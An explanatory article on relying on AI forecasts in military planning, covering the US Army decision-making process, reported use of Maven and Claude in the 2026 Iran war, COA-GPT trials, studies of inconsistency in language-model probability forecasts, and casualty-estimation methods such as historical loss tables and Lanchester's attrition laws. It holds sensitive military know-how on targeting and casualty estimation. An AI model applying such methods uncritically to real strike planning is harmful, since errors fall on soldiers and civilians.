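# Reliance on AI forecasts in military planning

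## What an AI forecast does in military planning

In military planning, a headquarters turns an order from above into a plan that its units can carry out. Before an attack, staff officers estimate how many soldiers their side will lose, whether the supporting aircraft will come back, how many civilians will die and how the enemy will respond. They have long made these predictions with war games, historical ratios and their own experience. Some armed forces, including those of the United States, now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work.

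They mostly do so through a *decision-support system*, which is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. (A 2026 study of such systems by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, uses a wider definition that also includes software that acts on information.) The *operator* is the staff member who queries the system, sets its inputs and passes on its answer. The *commander* is the officer who decides on the plan or strike and is accountable for it. In a large headquarters these are different people, so the commander often sees a number based on someone else's inputs.

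### From mission to decision

The US Army's planning method is called the military decision-making process. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), an army lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat, reports that division staffs still use it as their main way of planning. The steps below follow the Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for junior leaders, *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015).

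When a mission arrives from higher headquarters, the staff works out the tasks involved, the forces and time available, what it knows and what it must assume. It also drafts the criteria for judging its plans before any plan exists. It then prepares several *courses of action*, the alternative plans from which the commander will choose. Each must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, fit the commander's intent, differ clearly from the others and cover the whole operation. It must also be "acceptable", meaning that the losses and risk are proportionate to the advantage. To judge this, the staff needs an early, rough forecast of losses. Planners start from the numerical ratio between the two forces, adjust it for factors such as morale and training, and compare the result with historical minimum ratios for the type of attack.

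The fuller forecast comes from the war game. The staff plays out each course of action as a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander, tries to win, and projects the enemy's reactions and losses. The personnel officer estimates the unit's own battle losses, and the civil affairs officer assesses how the operation will affect civilians. The handbook tells players not to compare the plans while the game is running. Comparison is a separate, later step, after which the commander chooses a plan and the staff writes the order. A loss estimate from the war game can therefore pass through two more steps before anyone acts on it.

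The same handbook opens with a caution that planning cannot predict exactly what an operation will achieve, how the enemy will behave or how civilians will respond. Harrell reports that observers typically see divisions in exercises go straight from developing a plan to choosing targets, skipping the war game that should produce the loss estimates. This matters when judging AI, because a forecast that software delivers in seconds may sometimes replace a careful human estimate and at other times be the only estimate available.

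### What counts as a forecast

Suppose a brigade of 3,000 soldiers has to take a town across a river. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Plan A sends the brigade over two bridges at dawn, and Plan B sends it through a ford upstream at night. An operator asks the software about both plans, and it forecasts 60 casualties for Plan A and 35 for Plan B. A *casualty* here is a soldier lost to the unit for any reason, including death, wounds or capture.

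Both numbers are *conditional forecasts*, predictions of what will happen if the brigade carries out a stated plan under stated assumptions. If the operator had assumed a second enemy battery behind the town, the numbers should have been different. Both are also *point estimates*, single numbers given instead of a range of possible results. The range might be 40 to 90 for Plan A and 10 to 200 for Plan B. A commander who sees only "60" and "35" will not know that Plan B, which has the lower number, also has the worse worst case.

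Planners can use base rates and calibration to judge the software's probabilities. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If attackers lost more than 100 soldiers in 6 of 40 similar river crossings, the base rate for losses that high is 15 percent, and planners can compare the software's forecast with that figure. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If the software is well calibrated, about 15 in 100 of the events it gives a 15 percent chance will happen.

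A forecast does not settle which plan to choose. A recommendation such as "Choose Plan B" adds a judgement about how to weigh soldiers' lives against time and against the small chance of a catastrophe, so two commanders can accept the same forecast and reasonably pick different plans. An identification is a claim about what an object is now, for instance that the long building beside the bridge is a barracks, and an inspection can show that it was wrong. The battle can provide evidence against a forecast, but only against its predictions for the plan the commander chose. A bad result does not by itself prove a recommendation wrong, since sound choices sometimes end badly.

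The three depend on each other in use. If the building by the bridge is a school, a forecast of civilian deaths that treats it as a barracks will be far too low, however good the model is. Officials cited in the Bloomberg reporting in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* said the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, began with an error of this kind, an outdated record that listed the site as military.

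### Four things to predict

The main subjects of forecasts in military planning include the force's own losses (as in the river example), the survival of particular people or machines, and civilian deaths. A *collateral damage estimate* predicts, before a strike, the harm it will do to civilians and civilian property. The estimate can determine who has to approve the strike, because a force may set a *civilian casualty threshold*, the predicted number of civilian deaths above which a higher authority must approve it. If the threshold were five, the local commander could approve a strike with an estimate of four deaths, but one with an estimate of six would need higher approval. A small error in the estimate can therefore change who decides.

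The fourth is what the enemy will do, and the other three partly depend on it. An earlier CSET report on decision-support systems distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. According to the report, predictions about people lack both accurate models and directly observed data, and data about combat is scarce in any case. The report treats "What will the enemy do?" as a question whose uncertainty cannot be fully removed. The reach of a shell's blast can be predicted from physical laws. A casualty figure for a river crossing combines both kinds of prediction, because it depends on the blast and also on whether the defenders stand, withdraw or counterattack. The figure alone doesn't show which part of it comes from physics and which part is a guess about the opponent.

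People can also misinterpret a sound number. In a *framing effect*, their choices change when the same outcomes are described differently, such as saying that Plan A will result in 60 casualties or that 98 percent of the brigade will come through safely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it should be followed. The last two definitions depend on the machine's accuracy, so an observer who does not know how accurate a system is cannot say whether an officer who follows it is too trusting or one who overrules it is too stubborn.

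### Maven in the war with Iran and in Morocco

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, develops the Maven Smart System for the US military. The platform combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data for analysts and commanders. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to a US vice admiral cited by Business Standard, which was relaying the Financial Times. The same report cites researchers who thought the American total might since have come close to 50,000. The Marine Corps has now opened the system to all its commands, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

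The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs the American campaign, has described its use of AI only in general terms. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI tools screened incoming data and generated "points of interest" for analysts, but did not make targeting decisions. He declined to name the tools. People familiar with the operations told her anonymously that they included Maven, which ran Anthropic's large language model, Claude. A Financial Times report relayed by Business Standard describes a larger role than Hawkins did, with Maven helping to identify targets, prioritize them, recommend weapons and assess strike results.

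Most of these functions are identification, sorting or recommendation. The choice of a weapon is closest to a forecast, since it makes little sense without some expectation of its effect. But none of these accounts mentions a predicted number of deaths, on either side or among civilians.

The best-known claim about survival in this war is about a tool that speeds up intelligence sharing, not one that makes forecasts. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over Iran. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the tool converts top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and puts it in front of aircrews within two to three seconds, where people had needed 20 to 30 minutes. That may well keep crews alive, but it does not estimate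 the odds that an aircraft will return. Conley referred to supporting data but did not present it in the remarks that Seck quotes.

Officers spoke more openly about African Lion 2026, an exercise that US forces held in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that his operations centre had used the Palantir platform to make a decision in three minutes that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). Military and industry sources told the broadcaster that staff could ask questions about Maven's data in plain English through Claude. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. Leonguerrero compared only the speed of one decision in one drill, so his figures don't show whether the faster decision was as good.

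### COA-GPT and other planning tools

COA-GPT, which the US Army Research Laboratory built to draft courses of action (COAs), comes closer to forecasting. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a version in which the user enters the mission, the terrain and the positions of both forces. A large language model returns several plans within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch. The user picks one and asks for changes. The software runs the plan in a simulated battle and counts the losses only after the commander approves it, which is late if the forecast is supposed to help the commander choose.

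The laboratory took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for an army experiment on 17–29 July 2026. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says the software lets leaders "generate and compare" options, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory calls the software experimental. Its announcement, published during the exercise, contains no results and does not mention predicted losses.

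Other military units and schools have reached mixed conclusions about AI planning tools. Colonel Ryan Bell's air assault brigade spent a year building language models into its staff work and took them to a demanding exercise in April 2026. Bell decided against using them to develop courses of action because, as he put it in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". But he thought AI could test plans before contact with the enemy. The software was most useful in helping the staff send out a first warning order in under half an hour, which left officers more time for their own war game.

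In a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, software built courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, a commentary that supports smaller, AI-assisted staffs, adds that a single vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand. "Viable" meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, so a viable plan could still lead to a great many deaths.

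*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that students at the army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth met in November 2025 to check an AI's output of "red reaction", the moves of the opposing side. This output was a forecast of enemy moves, though it was made in a classroom exercise.

### What is public about casualty forecasts

The published figures on AI in the Iran war mostly measure activity. Central Command and other officials have given the number of targets struck (more than 1,000 in the first day), the time saved and the pages of text processed. None of these accounts compares an AI system's casualty prediction for a real operation with the outcome. They also don't establish whether Maven or any other system makes such predictions in combat. Secrecy is one likely reason. Almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still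 not released its findings on it, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The systems may have a different purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told him that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them. Lewis thought the greatest danger was that nobody checks the systems' answers afterwards.

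Arguments for or against relying on AI casualty forecasts must therefore rest largely on related evidence: prototypes in simulated battles, the methods staffs used before AI, what is known about targeting, and experiments on how people treat a machine's advice. Each differs from a real headquarters at war in some way, so how far its results apply must be judged separately.

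## Narrowing a commander's question to one a model can answer

A commander who has to get a battalion over a river might ask, "Can we take the crossing without heavy losses?" An experienced staff officer can work with that question because he has some idea of what this commander considers heavy and can ask about the rest. A simulation can't start until someone has turned every part of the question into a quantity. A language model will usually answer the vague question, but nobody will know which meaning of "heavy" the answer is based on. The operator should therefore narrow the question before using either one. Narrowing makes it possible to compute the answer and check it later, but each step leaves out something the commander may care about.

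### From "heavy losses" to a countable event

Suppose the battalion has 600 soldiers and the enemy holds the far bank. (All numbers in this example are invented.) "Losses" could mean deaths, casualties, boats and vehicles, or the battalion's ability to fight the next day. The operator picks deaths, which are easy to count and which few people will dispute afterwards. "Heavy" needs a number too, and the operator sets it at more than 5 percent of the battalion, or more than 30 dead. This definition excludes the wounded, so a crossing with 10 dead and 60 wounded counts as light, although the battalion has lost 70 soldiers, almost 12 percent of its strength.

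The operator then decides whose deaths to count. Counting only the 600 soldiers on the battalion's roll gives the fixed total that a survival rate needs, but it leaves out the engineers who steer the boats, the neighbouring company that stages a diversion and the civilians in the town. A plan can then look safer merely because it moves the danger onto people who aren't counted.

Next, the question needs a deadline, because a simulated battle has to stop at some point. If it stops 24 hours after the first boat leaves, the count omits a soldier who dies in hospital two weeks later and everyone who dies on the third day, when the enemy tries to retake the bank. Short deadlines favour plans that seize ground quickly but leave the battalion badly placed to hold it.

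The staff must also give the model the plan, including where and when the boats launch and how much artillery supports them. The answer is then a forecast conditional on that plan, and the staff can ask the same question about a second plan. This leaves out the commander's freedom to change course. A real commander might call off the crossing after losing the first four boats, but a model that follows the written plan to the end keeps sending boats and so overstates the worst losses. It may also understate them if the real units arrive late or in the wrong place.

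Holding the enemy's response fixed can change the answer more than any of this. The operator can have the defenders stay in their trenches and fire the one battery they have there today. This makes the result easy to reproduce, but it applies only to an enemy who doesn't adapt. Defenders who notice boats gathering on the opposite bank could bring up more guns overnight.

A predicted number of deaths also means little without an alternative to compare it with, so the operator asks the same question about a ford upstream. The two forecasts show which crossing is likely to cause fewer deaths, but they don't cover options nobody asked about. The option of not attacking is easy to forget, and someone has to request a separate forecast for it. Staying on the near bank may also lead to deaths, if the enemy shells it all week, or to none, if the enemy is about to withdraw.

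Last, the operator names the record that will determine the answer, such as the brigade's personnel report at the deadline, so that anyone can check whether the event happened. That record can be wrong at first, because a report written after 24 hours may list several dead soldiers as missing.

The commander's eight-word question has become something like this: "If the battalion crosses at the northern bend at 4 a.m. on Tuesday under the written plan, and the defenders respond as assumed, what is the chance that the brigade's personnel report of 4 a.m. on Wednesday will list more than 30 of the battalion's 600 soldiers as dead? What is the chance if it crosses at the ford instead?" A model can answer that, but the commander should decide whether it is still his question, and he can do so only if he sees the wording.

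### One simulation, five correct answers

Suppose the model simulates the crossing at the northern bend 1,000 times, varying the weather, the aim of the guns and the enemy's moves. In 700 runs 10 soldiers die, in 250 runs 40 die, and in 50 runs 200 die. The operator can report any of the following.

| What the operator asks | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| How many die in the middle run, counting from the lightest to the heaviest (the median)? | 10 |
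| How many die on average (the mean)? | 27 |
| How likely are more than 30 deaths? | 30% |
| How likely are 200 deaths? | 5% |
| What is the average soldier's chance of surviving? | 95.5% |

The mean is (700 × 10 + 250 × 40 + 50 × 200) ÷ 1,000 = 27, and the survival rate is 1 − 27/600 = 95.5 percent. All five answers are correct, and they would leave a commander with very different impressions. (How people react to the wording of a result is a separate matter from which result they get.)

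The median describes the ordinary case and contains almost no information about the disaster. The mean, 27, does reflect the disaster, because the worst 5 percent of runs account for more than a third of all simulated deaths, but no run has exactly 27 deaths. If all 600 soldiers died in each of the 50 worst runs, instead of 200, the mean would rise to 47 and the median would still be 10.

The survival rate can mislead because it averages over soldiers in very different positions. If the 100 soldiers in the first boats suffer half the deaths, each of them has a 13.5 percent chance of dying, compared with 2.7 percent for the other 500. The rate can also give the impression that each soldier faced a small, independent risk. If the risks were independent, a crossing with 200 dead would practically never happen. In this simulation it happens once in 20 runs, because the same guns hit everyone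 at once.

The 30 percent depends on the threshold the operator chose for "heavy" losses. With a threshold of 10 percent of the battalion, or 60 soldiers, the same 1,000 runs give a 5 percent chance of heavy losses. The operator could also truthfully report a 95 percent chance that no more than 40 soldiers will die. A commander who hears only that report has no reason to suspect that 200 soldiers die in the remaining runs, rather than 45.

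The assumption about the enemy matters at least as much. Suppose the 50 worst runs are the ones in which the defenders bring up more guns overnight. If the operator tells the model to keep the guns where they are, those runs disappear, the mean falls from 27 to about 18, and the worst case falls from 200 to 40. If the operator instead enters the intelligence officer's estimate that the guns will move one time in five, the mean rises to about 54. The original 5 percent chance that the guns would move was also a guess about the enemy, entered as an input, though it looks like a result of the simulation.

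The answer a commander needs depends on the decision. An officer who plans replacements for many such crossings can use the mean. A commander who has only one battalion, and could not hold the river after losing a third of it, should hear about the 5 percent first. It is safest to ask for the whole distribution, which here fits in one sentence.

### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

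Forecasting researchers have had to solve the same problem, because they can't score a forecast unless its question has a definite answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave every question a title, detailed criteria for deciding the outcome, and a date. They then had a language model discard questions whose criteria were unclear or didn't match the title.

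Even a precise question can produce bad forecasts if people answer a different one. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a case from the forecasting tournament that his Good Judgment Project won. The organisers asked whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong opinions read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The teams did find evidence of polonium. The best forecasters had given this a higher chance because they had worked through the several ways polonium could have got there. A staff officer who has spent three days on a plan could make the same mistake, answering "Is this a good plan?" when asked "Will more than 30 soldiers die?"

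According to a later session of the same course, published by Edge (2015), tournament questions must have clear-cut answers so that forecasts can be scored, "which means they have to be micro", while the debates they should inform are about much larger questions. The proposed remedy is to ask clusters of small questions that together bear on the large one. The essay *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* counts the same gap among the main obstacles to using forecasting methods in practice, because decision-makers can't always tell how a rigorous question connects to the choice they face.

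Automation can widen the gap between the question a commander asks and the one a model answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attempts to produce questions automatically drew on sources that regularly publish new figures, such as weather and share prices, which limited their usefulness. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs a model to select questions by first rejecting any that don't look forward in time or that a reader couldn't understand. The model then chooses the remaining question that matters to the most people, or reports that no good question exists. That order makes sense for building a test, but a staff that followed it would choose a minor question with a clear answer over an important one that nobody can score.

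In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find questions that are both scorable and informative. They interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts, about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which earlier events would change their minds. They used the replies to write 75 questions with definite answers. Eight forecasters, nearly all with an official record of unusual accuracy, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would shift their view on extinction. These estimates give each question a "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects to change their view on learning the answer, so even a dramatic event scores low if it is very unlikely.

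On average, the questions due for an answer by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions on two forecasting websites (p = .025). The evidence is thin, since it comes from eight people's guesses about how they would react, on a subject with no outcomes to check. The method is also slow, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each.

A staff could still borrow the idea. In the river example, the chance of more than 30 deaths is 30 percent. If scouts learn that the extra guns have moved, it rises to 100 percent, and if they learn that the guns have stayed, it drops to about 26 percent. There is a 5 percent chance that the scouts will find the guns have moved, so the staff should expect the news to change its forecast by about 7 points on average. It can work out the same figure for the depth of the ford or the state of the bridge,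 and send the scouts to check whichever would change the forecast most. The question "Will the guns move before dawn?" is narrow enough to score, and its answer could change the plan.

### When the same question gets different answers

In the simulation above, the chance of more than 30 deaths and the chance of 30 or fewer always add up to 100 percent, because both come from the same 1,000 runs. A language model that states probabilities directly may give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Researchers test for this by asking the model logically related questions and measuring how far its answers are from being consistent.

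*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes an early test that used 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants, including negations and paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues, who extended the test to ten logical rules, report that GPT-4 failed even simple checks of this kind. In their own test, a model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite a 60 percent chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites.

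One of the ten rules applies directly to military forecasts. It requires that the chance of an enemy counterattack, multiplied by the chance of heavy losses if one occurs, equal the chance of both. o1-mini broke this rule in 41 percent of cases on the website questions and 66 percent on questions made from news articles. Models in the study that followed the rule also tended to forecast more accurately. The link was much weaker for some other rules, and stronger models may simply be better at both following the rules and forecasting.

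Newer systems still have this problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, with web search, 1,587 questions about events after its training data ended. They added related questions for each and had the system answer every one separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 percent, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.047). For sets of three or more outcomes that covered every possibility, the sum was typically off by about 47 points. The system did much better on nested events, such as winning an election by at least 1 percent and by at least 5 percent. It sometimes gave the larger margin a higher probability, but these violations averaged under 2 points.

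Results vary a good deal with the model and with how its probability is obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, though the task was classifying texts rather than predicting events. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the sum of the two probabilities missed 100 percent by an average of 29 points when the researchers read each probability from the model's first output word, and by 12 points when the model wrote it out. Under the first method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Jev, a system built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by only 6 points. The paper also cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent on such pairs, which is surprising given the 22 points for GPT-5.1. Web search may explain the difference, since two separate queries can turn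 up different news.

Rewording a prompt can also change the results, even when the meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rephrased an instruction about investors for a model that labels texts. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Substituting synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could be chance. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking one model for several estimates instead of a single direct one made a difference of about 8 points. Presenting new information as a fact or as somebody's report made a difference of only 2 points, which was below the study's threshold for an effect that matters. Some wording changes are therefore harmless, but an operator has no obvious way to tell in advance which ones.

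*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for an operator. Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a share's recent returns and asked 14 linked questions about the next day's return, for 100 combinations of share and date. They then calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's answers, which also measures how inconsistent those answers are. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, this profit averaged 0.002, so shifting each answer by no more than about 0.2 percentage points would have made the answers consistent. For Mistral Small 3.2 it averaged 0.199, or about 20 points. The 15 models differed much less in accuracy.

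Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B the questions. Irrelevant remarks from the user raised the inconsistency, in the worst cases about tenfold. The two most harmful were "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and an expression of optimism, but even a mention of the user's morning coffee had a measurable effect. For this model a tenfold increase still means only about 2 points, which would rarely change a commander's mind. Less consistent models start with much higher inconsistency, but the remarks were not tested on them. Asking all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated the inconsistency.

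Yuan and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to reconcile linked forecasts from separate queries by reading the reasoning behind each one. This cut inconsistencies by 82 to 90 percent and improved accuracy by 9 percent on the usual score. Simply adjusting the numbers to make them consistent removed the contradictions completely but improved accuracy by less than 3 percent. If a model gives a 40 percent chance of more than 30 deaths and a 50 percent chance of more than 100, setting both to 45 percent makes them compatible without showing which was wrong.

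None of these experiments asked about deaths in battle, where the errors may be larger or smaller. When a simulation counts the losses, mistakes are more likely to come from translating the commander's question into settings. A language model that converts "heavy losses" into settings could choose a 24-hour limit for one plan and a 72-hour limit for another, and each run would still look sound.

### Signs of a badly narrowed question

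The commander's simplest check is to have the operator read out the question exactly as the system received it. If it still contains words such as "heavy", "success" or "acceptable", the system or its designer has decided what they mean. It is just as bad if the question has no deadline, or if the versions for the two plans differ in anything other than the plan. It also helps to ask what Wednesday's personnel report would have to contain for the predicted event to count as having happened. If the operator can't say, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

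The operator can test how much a forecast depends on the threshold by asking about several. In the river example, the operator can ask for the chance of more than 20, 50 and 100 deaths. The answers are 30, 5 and 5 percent, so the forecast depends greatly on whether "heavy" means more than 20 deaths or more than 50. If the probability ever rises as the number of deaths goes up, at least one of the answers is wrong.

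With a language model, the operator can ask the question and its opposite in two separate sessions and check that the two probabilities add up to 100 percent. Repeating the identical question is a poor substitute, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases and its inconsistencies remained. Andrews and Sarkar's result suggests that, for the forecast that goes to the commander, it is better to ask all the linked questions in one query. The operator should keep his own hopes and hunches out of that query. A forecast can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50 percent to everything would pass several of them.

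Another test is to change an input that should affect the forecast. If adding a second enemy battery leaves the predicted losses unchanged, the question may not have reached the part of the model that deals with artillery, or the model may have no such part. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the locally run models' estimates did not change in response to 16 to 29 percent of the sentences added as new information. New information can also change how a model interprets the question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which tested how adding news affects language models' forecasts, lists this "definition drift" among the main failures. After adding a new intelligence report, an operator should therefore have the model restate what it is counting and the end date.

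A question can be precise and still be one the software can't answer reliably. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators, and that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A tool trained on data from road marches may still produce an exact figure for a river crossing. The operator needs to know which kinds of operation the tool covers, and can legitimately tell a commander that it doesn't cover the one being planned.

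Before anyone runs the model, the commander can find the most serious fault in his question by asking himself what he would do if the answer were 5 percent or 30 percent. If he would cross the river either way, because the division's attack depends on it, then the chance of more than 30 deaths is the wrong thing to ask about. He may instead need to know which bend of the river is safer, or whether waiting a day would let the artillery find the enemy's guns.

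## Estimating a force's own losses and chances of survival

Once the question is precise enough to compute, a staff can estimate the answer in four main ways. It can apply loss rates from past battles, solve an equation that describes how two forces wear each other down, run a simulated battle many times, or use a model trained on data. One tool can combine several of these methods. In COA-GPT, for example, a language model writes the plan and a modified video game counts the losses.

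| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Output | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical rates | Unit strength, type of operation, number of days | Multiply strength by a past daily loss rate | Expected casualties | The coming battle differs from the past ones |
| Attrition equation | Size and effectiveness of both forces | Work out how each side's fire shrinks the other | Survivors on each side | Nobody can measure effectiveness beforehand |
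| Repeated simulation | Plan, terrain, weapons, rules for the enemy's behaviour | Play the battle many times, varying chance events | A range of losses with probabilities | A wrong rule distorts every run |
| Learned model | Records of past operations or patients | Fit a formula to the records and apply it to a new case | A rate or a probability | The new case is unlike the records |

### Loss rates from past battles

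*Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) reproduces the table that US Army staffs had in 1990 for estimating losses. The table puts a division's battle losses at 3.8 percent of its strength on the first day of an attack on a position and 1.9 percent on each later day. For an attack on a fortified zone, the figures are 6.3 and 3.2 percent.

Suppose a hypothetical division of 15,000 soldiers attacks for five days while replacements keep it at full strength. It loses 570 soldiers on the first day and 285 on each of the next four against an ordinary position, for a total of 1,710. Against a fortified zone, it loses 2,865. The operator therefore adds more than 1,100 casualties to the forecast by classifying a line of trenches as a "fortified zone". Illness and accidents add another 0.3 percent, or 45 soldiers, a day.

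The table has no entry for the enemy's quality, so the forecast is the same against veterans as against conscripts who are about to surrender. Its figures came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War, according to Anderson, and such old rates may be too high. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who built forecasts from historical records, found that casualty rates in conventional combat had declined even as weapons became deadlier, because armies spread out over more ground. The Dupuy Institute's *Attrition In Future Land Combat* (2017) summarises this work.

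An average casualty rate also obscures the worst days. Kuhn (1992), in *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, reports on a four-year study for the Pentagon and warns that figures for a whole army can obscure the few intense fights that matter most to surgeons and to the officers who send replacements. Kuhn also confirmed Pentagon officials' suspicion that the official projections for a war in Europe kept changing even though the scenario hardly did.

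Dupuy tried to make the method account for both sides. His Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model compares the combat power of the two forces and includes values for leadership, morale, training, experience and logistics. Anderson reports that the institute continuing his work draws on records of 752 division-level engagements from the twentieth century. It judges a force's will to fight partly by the share of its soldiers who became prisoners. This measure is sensible for a past battle, but before a new war a planner has to guess that share from how the same army behaved in an earlier war.

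### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised the best-known attrition equations during the First World War. They describe a fight in which every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy, so each side loses soldiers at a speed proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. Let B and R be the numbers of blue and red soldiers, and let b and r be the number of enemies that one soldier on each side puts out of action per hour. Then

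dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

where the left side of each equation is the change in that force per hour. Dividing one equation by the other removes time. Adding up the changes over the whole battle then gives a relation that *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) calls the equation of state:

bB² − rR² = constant

In an invented example, blue starts with 1,000 soldiers and red with 800, and both are equally effective. With b and r both set to 1, the constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000. When red has no soldiers left, R is zero, so B² is 360,000. Blue therefore has 600 survivors and has lost 400 soldiers.

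If red is 20 percent more effective, the constant is 1,000² − 1.2 × 800² = 232,000. Its square root is about 482, so blue loses about 518. A 20 percent error in a value that nobody can measure before the battle raises the predicted losses by almost 30 percent. If red is 56 percent more effective, the two forces wipe each other out.

Because the equations square the size of each force, numbers count for more than skill. A force half the size of its enemy has to be four times as effective just to draw. Concentrating forces is also an advantage. If the 800 red soldiers arrive in two groups of 400, and blue destroys the first before meeting the second, blue loses only about 175 soldiers.

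Real battles depart from this equation for several reasons, one of which is that few forces fight to the last soldier. If red withdraws after losing 30 percent of its strength, blue's losses in the equal fight fall from 400 to about 179. A forecast therefore depends heavily on when the enemy gives up, which is a matter of human behavior that the equation doesn't include.

The equation also assumes aimed fire. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the square law suits direct fire, while linear laws suit ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, such as shelling. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out the linear version, in which bB − rR stays constant and a force can no longer make up for poor skill with a few extra soldiers. With the same 1,000 against 800, blue loses 800 soldiers instead of 400. If red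 is 20 percent more effective, blue loses 960. Most battles mix both kinds of fire, so a planner has to choose between laws whose loss estimates differ by a factor of two in this example.

Past battles don't settle which Lanchester law to use. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a reanalysis of the battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in force levels, a logarithmic law for 94 percent, and the linear law for 90 percent. Since all three fit well, a close fit is weak evidence for any one of them. At Kursk, where German and Soviet armies fought in 1943, the basic laws failed, and the effectiveness values seemed to change during the battle. Analysts in studies like these usually estimate those values from the battle itself, but a forecaster needs them beforehand.

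*Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which the attacker's casualties grew in proportion to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. If an attacker doubled its force against the same defenders, its casualties would rise by about 60 percent. The square law instead predicts that doubling blue's force to 2,000 would cut its losses from 400 to 167. Perhaps a larger force offers more targets, or perhaps commanders send larger forces against the positions they expect to be hardest.

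### Simulations and models that learn

A planner who doesn't know how effective the enemy is can calculate losses for several possible values. Suppose red's effectiveness is equally likely to be 0.6, 1.0 or 1.4 times blue's. The square law then gives blue losses of about 215, 400 and 678, which average 431. This is more than the 400 for an average enemy because blue's losses rise more against a stronger enemy than they fall against a weaker one. A *Monte Carlo simulation*, such as the 1,000 simulated river crossings, does this for many uncertain inputs at once.

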